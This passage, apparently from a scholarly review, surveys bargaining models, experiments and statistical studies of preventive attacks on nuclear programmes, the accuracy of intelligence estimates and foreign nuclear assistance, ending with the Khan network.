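A state may keep inspectors out to hide a programme or to leave A unsure whether it has the weapon. If it is hiding a programme, it wants A to think it is unarmed, usually so that it can finish the weapon before A attacks, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, whereas relying on doubt requires A to think it may well be armed. In the example with a greedy and a fearful power, A's estimate of the probability that B is armed must stay between 30% and 60%. If B hid its programme so well that this estimate fell to zero, a greedy A would attack.

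The two policies also call for different behaviour once the programme succeeds. If B hid the programme to get a deterrent, it now has to reveal the weapon, because the weapon cannot deter anyone who does not suspect it exists. If B relies on doubt, it stays silent whether the programme succeeds or fails, so A cannot treat a refusal of inspections as proof of a hidden weapon. Some states have a reason to keep hiding even after they succeed. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, notes that a strong state can gain tactical surprise in a war if its opponent thinks it is weak, although it would get better terms in a negotiation by showing its strength.

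A state can also get some deterrence from its nuclear technology without creating any doubt about whether it has a bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of Japan, which accepts inspections and which no serious analyst suspects of having one. Its rivals know that it could build a bomb, within about a year by a 1999 American estimate, and might use it if a war lasted long enough. Deterrence by doubt has the advantage that an attacker cannot count on such a delay. Fuhrmann applies the term "deterrence by doubt" only to states that have not built a bomb. He excludes Israel after 1967 because almost everyone believes it has nuclear weapons, so its refusal to confirm this leaves little doubt.

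Fuhrmann considers deterrence by doubt especially likely to cause instability. B has to keep A's suspicion within certain limits, but B may not know what they are, and A may misread B's signals. In the example, a false report that raised A's estimate of the chance that B has the weapon from 45% to 80% would lead a fearful A to attack, even if B had never had it.

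## Laboratory and survey experiments on power shifts

The models assume that a state calculates what it would gain by attacking and acts accordingly. Experimenters have tested this by paying people to play the game. One subject plays state A, whose chance of winning a war is about to fall, and another plays state B. B offers A a share of some money, and A either accepts or fights. If A fights, a computer picks the winner at random, using odds both players know.

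### A longer future

In Fearon's model, A is more likely to attack the more it cares about later periods. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this with 72 students, who divided $1 in each period. A had a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 30% chance in every later one. War cost each player a one-time 20 cents, and the winner received the whole dollar in every remaining period. The probability that the game continued after each period served as the discount factor δ, and was fixed at 0.3 for half the subjects and 0.7 for the rest.

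If the probability is 0.7, attacking at once is worth $2.13 to A on average. The best peace that B can credibly offer is worth $1.56, so A should always attack. If the probability is 0.3, attacking is worth only $0.80, and A should accept any first offer of at least $0.73. Each subject played 11 opponents, then all of them again. Subjects earned an average of $17 in the short version and $24 in the long one, including a $10 show-up fee.

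| First-period attacks | Short future (0.3) | Long future (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0% | 100% |
| First run, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| Second run, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| First run, offers of at least $0.70 | 24% | 43% |
| Second run, offers of at least $0.70 | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the length of the future made no difference until subjects had some experience. After that, the gap between the two versions was 12 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The gap was much clearer among generous offers, where theory predicts the largest difference.

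B's low offers partly explain the high attack rate in the short version. In the second run, B offered $0.63 on average, ten cents less than the minimum A should accept, so A was often right to refuse. Even an offer of exactly $0.70 was about three cents less than A could expect from a war.

Tingley also ran the long version with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to attack, although the margin of error includes zero. The lecture had covered how repetition supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so students who copied its lesson would have attacked less. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently used a different model and also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

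### The payoff from attacking now

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) reports a larger experiment, with 470 students in Nanjing split between seven versions of the game. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. If player A fought in either stage, the winner took all 20 tokens and each player paid 5. A's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Subjects played 20 rounds and received one yuan for every five tokens. In the main versions, they earned about $10 each.

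Attacking in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to A. A war in the second stage is worth only 1 token to A, so if A has already received 10 tokens, B can keep everything in that stage without provoking a fight. B therefore cannot credibly promise A more than 10 tokens in total, and A should attack in the first stage.

In another version, A's chance of winning started at 70%. Attacking was then worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 should have prevented war. Two more versions kept the original odds but set each player's cost of war at 9 tokens in one and 1 token in the other.

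| Version | Value of attacking to A | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks | Actual attacks when B offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 9 | 7 | 0% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| A starts at 70% | 9 | 0% | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Basic version | 11 | 100% | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| War costs 1 | 15 | 100% | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Subjects attacked more often when attacking paid more, but the rate rose gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. This is unsurprising when attacking and accepting paid nearly the same. In the basic version, a subject who accepted 10 tokens gave up one token on average, worth about three American cents, and avoided a 20% chance of losing 5. An offer of 10 also splits the 20 tokens equally, which many subjects probably thought fair. But about a third of those offered 10 tokens accepted even when war cost only 1, which is harder to explain because they gave up 5 tokens on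 average.

Subjects also attacked when, in theory, they should not have. In the version where A started at 70%, a quarter of those offered all 10 tokens fought anyway. But about half of B's offers in this version were below 9 tokens, which A should refuse. Roughly two thirds of the attacks followed these low offers, so the offers caused more of the wars than A's eagerness to fight did.

When war cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have satisfied A, but A mostly held out for 10. B learned to offer 10, and attacks had almost stopped by the later rounds.

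A few subjects also fought at a loss in the second stage. In the basic version, this happened in 11% of the games that reached that stage, nearly always when B's two offers totaled less than 10 tokens. Unlike A in Fearon's model, some people evidently will give up tokens to punish a bad deal. This did little to deter B, whose second-stage offers fell almost to zero.

Abbink and colleagues attribute the lower attack rate in the 70% version to the smaller power shift. But they made the shift smaller by making A weaker at the start, which also lowers the value of attacking now. In their model, as long as A's later chance of winning is below 50%, the prediction depends only on A's current chance of winning and the cost of war. The model therefore predicts an attack when A's chance falls from 80% to 45%, but not when it falls from 70% to 10%. The comparison therefore shows that people respond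 to what they can win today. Neither this experiment nor Tingley's increased the size of the fall while holding A's current strength constant, so they provide little evidence on whether a larger shift by itself leads to more attacks.

### Promises and conversation

If the commitment problem causes these wars, letting B bind itself should end them. In one version, B's offer for the second stage was binding, so B could promise A the 11 tokens it needed. The attack rate fell only from 56.6% to 44.3%. B promised too little in 42% of games, and when it promised at least 11, A still attacked 32% of the time. In theory, B should gain 10 tokens per game from being able to commit, but its average payoff hardly changed (3.6 tokens against 3.7), while A's rose from 10.2 to 11.8.

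In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested both of Fearon's explanations for war and found a stronger effect. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This fits Fearon's argument that A may attack even when neither side has secrets. It does not imply that B can safely hide whether it is arming, which is the secret that matters in Debs and Monteiro's model.

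In the Nanjing experiment, conversation reduced attacks more than binding promises did. When the two players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, the attack rate fell to 28.9%. Many pairs agreed to split the tokens 5–5 in both stages, which requires B to hand over tokens after A has lost the power to demand them. A refused a first-stage offer of 5 tokens 31% of the time with messages and 66% of the time without them. B's formal announcement of what it would offer in the second stage had no effect in either version. In theory, both the messages and the announcement are cheap talk, and the experiment does not show why only the messages worked. Students at the same university may find it easier to trust each other than rival governments do.

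Keeping the same pair together for all 20 rounds reduced attacks to 37.4%. This need not contradict Tingley's finding that a longer future makes war more likely, because in Tingley's game A stays weak for as long as play continues. In the Nanjing experiment, A recovered its full strength at the start of every round and could punish B for the last one. A state does not recover its position this way after a rival gets a nuclear weapon, so Tingley's game is closer to the problem in this literature.

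In an earlier experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) found that weapons deterred attacks better when players could not observe each other's stockpiles, broadly as Baliga and Sjöström's model would suggest. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, though it did not necessarily prevent an arms race.

Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered a new experiment that adds a drawback to trade. Closer economic ties increase the total to be divided but speed up B's rise, which A can slow with sanctions. Dong and Huang predict war at a medium level of integration, where the power shift is large and sanctions are still weak, and peace at a high level, because B fears severe sanctions.

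### How far the results carry over to governments

Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing whether the incentive itself affects behavior. The subjects did not choose their roles and had no history of disputes, and the experimenters could change one payoff at a time. Subjects attacked more when the future was longer or war cost less, and this design makes that result fairly strong evidence for the mechanism. Historical cases can rarely provide such evidence because nobody can measure how much a past government cared about the future.

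I do not expect the attack rates to carry over to real governments, and neither do the experimenters. Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The subjects also faced a much easier problem than a government does. They knew the odds of winning and were certain that B was about to grow stronger, so they never had to judge from incomplete intelligence whether B was arming or how far it had got. These experiments therefore do not test the predictions of Debs and Monteiro, and of Bas and Coe, about detection and mistaken wars.

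Experience is another difficulty. Tingley's subjects showed the predicted overall difference only after playing 11 opponents, and a government may face this decision once. Advisers might make up for this inexperience by explaining the logic, as the lecture did, or they might disagree with each other. Tingley suggests that officials used to shifting power would reach the equilibrium sooner than students, and sees no reason why they would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. This is plausible but untested with officials.

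### Public support for a strike

Refusing an offer in a laboratory game does not involve killing anyone, whereas surveys can ask about a military attack, although respondents face no consequences for their answers. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States about a country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In Britain, about 34% supported a military strike if the country was not a democracy and 21% if it was. In the United States, the figures were about 53% and 42%.

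Tomz and Weeks attribute the difference mainly to respondents' beliefs that a nuclear-armed democracy was less threatening and that attacking one was morally worse. Beliefs about a strike's costs or chance of success mattered much less.

In Fearon's model, it should not matter whether the rising state is a democracy, because a rising democracy gains the same bargaining power as a rising dictatorship. The threat explanation fits better with Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which the harm from a rival's weapon depends on what kind of state the rival is. Moral reluctance would work like a higher cost of war. The survey measures what voters would support, but a government might strike without asking them or hold back from a strike they favour.

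Later surveys in many countries have also found that people are more reluctant to attack democracies, but researchers disagree about why. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that respondents are reluctant because the word "democracy" leads them to picture a mostly white country. An earlier survey by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey gives this idea some support, since respondents, when asked to guess, thought a democracy was more likely to be mostly white.

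Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. When Dafoe and colleagues asked people to describe the country in their own words, before any question about race, none mentioned skin colour. This is weak evidence, because people may make an assumption about race without writing it down. Rathbun and colleagues' own experiments are more convincing. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one, and they remained less willing to attack a democracy even when the survey took race into account.

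## What the statistics on attacks and intelligence estimates show

Unlike the students in these experiments, governments usually have to guess whether a rival is about to grow stronger, and in a small number of cases they have acted on their guesses. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and tested what made such cases more likely.

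### Which programmes states attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps count an attack if a government used force against nuclear facilities to delay the development of a bomb. Serious consideration of an attack is harder to establish, so they look for evidence that a leader or cabinet member authorised a strike that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, including one after 2000. They hit the programmes of only four countries.

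| Programme | Attacker | Years | Target and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Britain and its allies | 1942–44 | Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, in wartime |
| Iraq | Iran | 1980 | Research reactor under international safeguards, in wartime |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | The same reactor, in peacetime |
| Iran | Iraq | 1984–88 | Unfinished civilian power plant, in wartime |
| Iraq | United States | 1991 | Many sites, in wartime |
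| Iraq | United States and Britain | 1993, 1998 | Inactive sites under inspectors' seal, as punishment |
| Syria | Israel | 2007 | Reactor not yet in operation, in peacetime |

The list predates the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

In four of the seven rows, the target was a civilian plant or a site under international inspection. Safeguards make it harder to misuse a reactor today, but they cannot bind its owner in later years, so they do not remove the commitment problem. Fuhrmann adds that states with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst about each other, even when inspectors find nothing wrong.

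Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant, for example, were part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Such cases provide little evidence about whether a nuclear programme can cause a war. Only the Israeli strikes of 1981 and 2007 clearly fit the models, in which a state at peace attacks to prevent a shift in power.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests differed. According to FORRT's entry on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and obtained the same coefficient for past violence, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so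 the association is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. If the model is logistic, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, past violence multiplied the odds by anything from 2.4 to more than 100.

The bargaining models can account for this result. They measure the losses from war as a share of the value of what is in dispute, so the same losses are a smaller share when the dispute is more serious. Past fighting is a reasonable sign of a serious dispute.

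The result for autocracy and the surveys on attacking democracies fit those models less well. Fuhrmann points out that every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies built or considered building the bomb. But this pattern rests on four countries, three of them in the Middle East. Governments also seriously considered attacking two democracies, Israel and India.

An earlier version of the study with the same title, by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attacks. This finding is harder to reconcile with the models, since the cost of war is central to A's decision in all of them. Individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military costs, and that India feared condemnation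 if it bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant. He acknowledges in a note that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

### Whether attacks come when the weapon is near

Past wars and types of government may explain which states attack each other, but they change too slowly to explain why an attack comes in a particular year. Bas and Coe's model of a two-stage programme predicts that A will wait to attack until B seems close to success. To test this, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* divides nuclear programmes into episodes, counting a new one each time a country had to start again from the first stage, as Iraq did after 1981 and again after the 1991 Gulf War. The test covers 22 episodes and leaves out the American and British programmes, which had no plausible attacker.

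Bas and Coe classify a programme as "nearing success" if the potential attacker thought the weapon might be four years away or less. They use the lower end of the most likely range, so an estimate of three to ten years counts. For 15 of the 22 episodes, they rely on American estimates that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compiled in 2014, even when the likely attacker was another country.

They also revised Fuhrmann and Kreps's list of attacks. They added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2007 strike on Syria, and removed the attacks of 1993 and 1998 because these were meant as punishment.

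Chicago Policy Review gives the results for 219 observations, presumably one for each year of a programme. The probability of attack was about 6% when a programme was nearing success and 1.9% when it was not. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. Bas and Coe conclude that a programme's progress, and intelligence about it, explain most of these disputes, a relationship earlier studies had not found.

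There is little evidence on actual attacks. At a rate of 6%, even 219 observations would contain only about 13 attacks, so moving one or two from one group to the other could change the ratio considerably.

Both of Israel's peacetime strikes are also exceptions to the predicted pattern. Bas and Coe assume that no potential attacker thought Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007 was nearing success, because neither had finished the reactor it needed. Coe's 2012 account used the same two strikes as examples of an attacker discovering that its target was close to success. A simpler explanation may be that the best opportunity to attack came early. Fuhrmann notes that each country then depended on a single site, whereas a developed programme like Iran's has several. Bas and Coe's model does not account for this because it keeps the cost and effectiveness of an attack constant as the programme advances.

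The result for serious consideration of an attack is larger but has a different weakness. Bas and Coe did not have Soviet or Israeli intelligence estimates, so they inferred that the Soviet Union thought South Africa was close to a bomb, and that Israel thought the same of Pakistan, partly from Fuhrmann and Kreps's notes on possible attacks. Those notes are fullest where a government did consider attacking, so evidence of alarm is easier to find in the cases where the theory predicts it. Bas and Coe report that their results hold when several doubtful cases are removed, but that does not correct for the uneven evidence.

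### How often intelligence is wrong

In the models, the quality of A's intelligence is a number that can take any value. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) provides some real values, based on American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Of the 199 assessments clear enough to test, almost 80% were correct. Another 54 were too vague to test because they used words like "could" or "might".

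The average conceals a sharp improvement. The rates in the next table follow from the counts in Miller's online appendix.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Predicted proliferation when it did occur | 78% | 77% |
| Predicted proliferation when it did not occur | 72% | 8% |
| Predictions stated as certain that came true | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

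American analysts became much less likely to raise false alarms, but no better at recognising countries that would seek the weapon. Jelnov and colleagues include false alarms in their model, but Debs and Monteiro do not.

The last row is relevant to David Lake's objection that governments can be certain of something false. In 1957 and 1958, when analysts said they were certain that a country would seek nuclear weapons, they were wrong more than half the time.

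These rates cannot simply be inserted into the models. Many of the assessments concern friendly countries that the United States would never have attacked, including 20 each on West Germany and Japan. Most of the assessments also look ahead ten years, while A in the models wants to know what B is doing now. Miller does find that analysts were less likely to miss proliferation by adversaries, which is somewhat reassuring. He attributes the overall improvement to learning from early failures. Satellites are an unlikely cause, because the first American reconnaissance satellites were not aimed at the European allies or Japan, where the estimates improved most. A similar estimate from 1974 was 89% correct.

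Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates of a nuclear programme's progress are more common. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by Montgomery and Mount, found that the United States overestimated programmes' progress more often than it underestimated it or got it right. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) likewise found that most forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. But Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. His research compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War.

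Some of this disagreement arises because the studies count different things. Agencies can predict too many nuclear states and still be surprised by the few that succeed. That does not explain why Bollfrass disagrees with Montgomery and Mount, since both studies examined how well agencies tracked programmes. They may disagree because they chose different cases or defined errors differently.

Bollfrass also calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, but a high overall score can mislead when few countries want the bomb. If one country in twenty had a programme, an agency that always reported "no programme" would be right 95% of the time, but its reports would be useless for deciding when to attack.

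In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, it matters a great deal whether A overestimates or underestimates B's chance of getting the weapon. In the earlier example, that chance rises by one percentage point per period, and A attacks once it exceeds 6.6%. The next table shows what happens if A consistently misjudges it.

| A's estimate of the risk | A attacks in period | B gets the weapon first |
|---|---|---|
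| Twice the true risk | 4 | 6% |
| Correct | 7 | 19% |
| Half the true risk | 14 | 61% |

The usual danger is that A attacks too early if Montgomery and Mount are right, or that a weapon arrives before A is ready to act if Bollfrass is right.

A single surprise cannot show how good intelligence estimates are. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which came in 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected it to take 20 years. The agencies' estimate of a most probable date still allowed for an earlier one. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) compares this kind of problem to that of a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have judged poorly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such judgments can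 show which is more likely.

Bollfrass also finds that intelligence estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports, and more accurate where international inspections were stricter. Bas and Coe assume that A is equally likely to learn B's stage throughout the programme. If large programmes are harder to follow, A's information may instead get worse as B approaches success, when A needs it most.

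### What the data leave out

A list of nuclear programmes cannot include those that governments decided not to start for fear of attack. In Debs and Monteiro's example, this omission would hide almost all of the effect of better intelligence.

| Chance that A detects a programme | Programmes per 100 encounters | Share of programmes attacked | Wars per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 82% | 82 |
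| 0.5 | 52 | 82% | 74 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 82% | 64 |
| 0.825 or more | 0 | no cases | 0 |

The share of programmes attacked stays the same because B must remain indifferent between arming and not arming. As A's intelligence improves, A launches fewer attacks on suspicion, which keeps B's chance of escaping attack if it arms at 18%. A researcher who studied only actual programmes would conclude that intelligence makes no difference, although in the example better intelligence reduces the number of wars and eventually prevents them all.

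The same logic may explain why Fuhrmann and Kreps found that costs did not deter attacks. Halving the cost of war in this example makes B arm less often, but A still attacks 82% of the programmes that exist. Cost affects the share attacked only when it is so high that A would never fight. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the models. It does not support them either, because poor measures of cost could produce the same result.

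A list of programmes also omits mistaken attacks on states that had no programme. In the example, such attacks make up 31 of the 74 wars when the detection rate is 0.5. Iraq in 2003 appears in Bas and Coe's data because it had a programme before 1991. A state with no earlier programme that was attacked on a false suspicion might not appear.

Even for known programmes, the dates are uncertain. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether their results hold with different start and end dates. The cases in Bas and Coe's data include Israel and Pakistan, whose year of success is disputed. Bas and Coe end each opportunity to attack in the estimated year of success or the last year in which a government seriously considered attacking, whichever is later. The length of an opportunity can therefore depend on the behaviour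 that the test is meant to explain.

The decision to attack may influence intelligence estimates as well as result from them. A government that already wants war may press its analysts for alarming conclusions, or give more weight to analysts who offer them. Montgomery's most important recommendation, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Weapons grade*, is to keep intelligence work separate from policy. If governments have not done so, an alarming estimate just before an attack does not show that the estimate caused the attack.

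Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used information available at the time to forecast changes in power between pairs of states, which avoids relying on what officials said they believed. They found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. Using forecasts is closer to the theory than comparing wars with the shifts that later occurred, because a successful preventive war stops the shift. It also draws on many more cases than the nuclear record. But forecasts based on general measures of national power are better suited to a slow change in the balance than to a secret weapons programme.

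A single average for the whole nuclear age may not describe any particular period well. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the causes of proliferation may have changed since 1945, as nuclear technology became easier to obtain and an international system grew up to restrict it. The accuracy of American assessments also changed greatly in just three years.

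## How outside help and smuggling networks speed diffusion

A weapons programme's past pace does not reliably predict its future pace if a foreign supplier can quickly change it. A state that has failed for years to enrich uranium may buy a design that works, or a friendly government may build the plant for it. In the models, such help raises λ, the chance per period that B gets the weapon. The increase may be sudden, and A may not notice it.

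### Open help and secret help

Suppose B's chance of success is 2% per period for three periods, and a foreign delivery then raises it to 10%, well above the 6.6% at which A attacks in the earlier example. If A knows about the delivery, it waits three periods and attacks just before the equipment can help B. If the delivery is secret, A still believes B's chance is 2% and holds off until it finds out.

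| Periods before A discovers the help | Chance that B already has the weapon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 67% |

Help that A knows about can leave B worse off. In the earlier example of a two-stage programme, doubling B's chance of clearing the first stage from 10% to 20% cut its chance of getting the weapon from 44% to 8%, because A stopped waiting. If A does not learn of the help and waits as long as before, the same doubling raises B's chance of getting the weapon to 52%. So B may do better to refuse help that it cannot hide.

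Bas and Coe used their 2012 model to make predictions about arms transfers. An attack becomes more likely as a transfer becomes more probable, so even opening talks with a supplier can be dangerous. If talks raise the chance of a delivery next period from 5% to 10%, then before anything has shipped, B crosses the threshold at which A attacks. The danger also grows with how much the delivery would shift the balance of power, so a superpower is a riskier supplier than a state with modest resources. A may also fear for its own supplies if its army depends on a foreign patron and the two fall out. It may then attack while it still has the advantage, even though B has acquired nothing.

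They advise suppliers who want to avoid causing a war to change their deliveries slowly and to conceal signs of coming changes. If both sides have patrons, they advise the patrons to match each other's deliveries. Slow delivery helps only if A is not too patient, as in the earlier example of a shift spread over six periods. Concealment has a more serious drawback, at least for nuclear weapons, because it prevents a war by making it easier for B to get the bomb. It may also fail to prevent the war if A suspects secret deliveries and attacks without evidence. Bas and Coe noted that research on conventional arms transfers and conflict had produced mixed results, and they knew of no study that linked nuclear assistance to conflict.

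### Why states help others to arm

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig collected data on what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) defines a state as receiving such assistance if another state helps it design or build nuclear weapons, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build a plant that could make such material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The definition excludes reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles. The last column below, on whether the recipient later built a bomb, combines his dates with later events.

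| First help | Recipient | Supplier | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | China | Soviet Union | 1964 |
| 1959 | Israel | France | 1967 |
| 1971 | Japan | France | no |
| 1974 | Pakistan | France, China | 1990 |
| 1975 | Taiwan | France | no |
| 1976 | Iraq | Italy | no |
| 1979 | Brazil | Germany | no |
| 1980 | Egypt | France | no |
| 1984 | Iran | China, Pakistan | no |
| 1986 | Algeria | China | no |
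| 1997 | Libya | Pakistan | no |
| 1997 | North Korea | Pakistan | 2006 |

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found no support in these data for economic explanations of such deals. In a talk based on his book of the same name, Kroenig (2010) offers an alternative, starting from the idea that a new nuclear state mainly harms countries strong enough to invade it. They can no longer threaten it credibly, they may get drawn into its crises, and their promises to protect its neighbours lose value. A country that could never have invaded loses little, and gains if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival. He concludes that a state is more likely to help if it is weak relative to the recipient, if the two share an enemy, and if it does not depend on a superpower for protection.

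In terms of the models, the supplier is a third state that raises λ because A will bear most of the resulting loss of power. French help to Israel is his clearest case. Egypt led the Arab states opposed to Israel and supported the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. In 1958 Israel had only an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave Israel a bomb design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. By the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had got, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

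The Soviet Union's help to China fits Kroenig's reasoning less well. The two shared an enemy, and Moscow feared an American attack on the mainland after the 1958 crisis in the Taiwan Strait. But the Soviet Union was far stronger than China and had a long land border with it, so by that reasoning it had much to lose from a Chinese bomb. It trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, then stopped in 1960 as relations broke down. China tested a bomb four years later. Wellerstein, a historian who reviewed Kroenig's book, points to Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, as another awkward case. The United States let Britain take part and essentially accepted that this would lead to a British weapon, but Kroenig's definition leaves the case out.

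Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, gives commerce a much larger role. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices and looser rules on how it uses the equipment. Great powers want to stop this but must cooperate to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union did in 1975, when they began setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states got nuclear weapons in the 30 years to 1974, two in the next 16 years and one in the 24 years after that.

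The timing supports her theory, but less strongly than it appears from the counts. The United States, the first of the seven, built its bomb before there was a market. The states that most wanted nuclear weapons and could most easily build them probably also did so early, whether or not suppliers were competing. Her theory predicts that proliferation will increase as more great powers compete, but her data end in 2014, too early to test this.

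Kroenig's list is consistent with both explanations. Between 1971 and 1980, six countries got their first help from France, Italy or Germany, all of which had nuclear technology to sell. None of the three could have invaded the countries it helped, so Kroenig's theory also predicts that they would worry little about the consequences. After 1980, every new recipient got its help from China or Pakistan, roughly as one would expect if the Suppliers Group restrained its members and left outsiders as the remaining suppliers.

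Gheorghe also points out that destroying a plant achieves little if its owner can buy another and put it somewhere safer, which the attack models mostly omit. A competitive market therefore makes an attack more attractive by raising λ, but less attractive by shortening the time B would stay disarmed.

### How much faster help makes a programme

Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raises a country's risk of getting nuclear weapons in any given year by 711%, to about eight times the risk without it. Much of this increase could arise because suppliers help countries that already want the bomb. Among the 18 countries with a weapons programme, the increase is 338%, to a little over four times. In Bas and Coe's model, an increase of that size would lift a programme's yearly chance of success from 2% to nearly 9%, past the 6.6% threshold.

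These estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 17 times for countries with a programme. At the bottom of that range, help would make almost no difference to when A attacks. Only nine countries in his data got the weapon by 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) received sensitive assistance. He found the same pattern when he dropped each of the three in turn, and a larger effect when he compared recipients with otherwise similar countries. But such comparisons cannot correct for unmeasured factors such as a government's determination, which may both attract a supplier and speed up the work.

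The coding also raises doubts because the list includes Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing help, while the text says Egypt failed to find a supplier. Industrial capacity had a much bigger effect than foreign help, multiplying the risk by about 30.

In a 2013 chapter called "Stop Helping Me", Alexander Montgomery argued that outside help can hinder a nuclear programme. His earlier work stressed tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire only through practice. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a metal cylinder at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often crash their machines. A state that imports parts instead of learning to make them may own a lot of equipment it cannot run.

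Differences in what suppliers send probably explain much of this disagreement. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. China also supplied highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. France built Israel's plant and trained its scientists. In both cases the recipient got experienced people along with the hardware, and a smuggler can less easily provide those people.

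Researchers disagree about civilian help too. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) discuss Kroenig's findings alongside Fuhrmann's argument that even peaceful cooperation agreements can raise the risk of proliferation. India, for instance, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. By contrast, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian programme adds technical capacity but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. *Supply to Deny* holds that studies of the risks have overshadowed how nuclear supply has strengthened nonproliferation. If civilian help raises λ slightly but greatly increases A's chance of detecting a weapons programme, it could easily reduce the number of bombs.

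A donor may also learn from giving help. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel 2022) models technical assistance that brings the weapon closer but shows the donor how competent the recipient's scientists are. The donor can then better judge how much it must concede to keep the recipient from arming, and this is sometimes worth the faster progress. Only a state that gives the help openly, or at least knows about it, gains this advantage. When the help comes from a smuggler, the state trying to prevent arming faces the faster programme without learning how competent the scientists are.

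### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them to build the country's enrichment programme, buying parts from European firms. He later used the same contacts to run a business that resold the technology.

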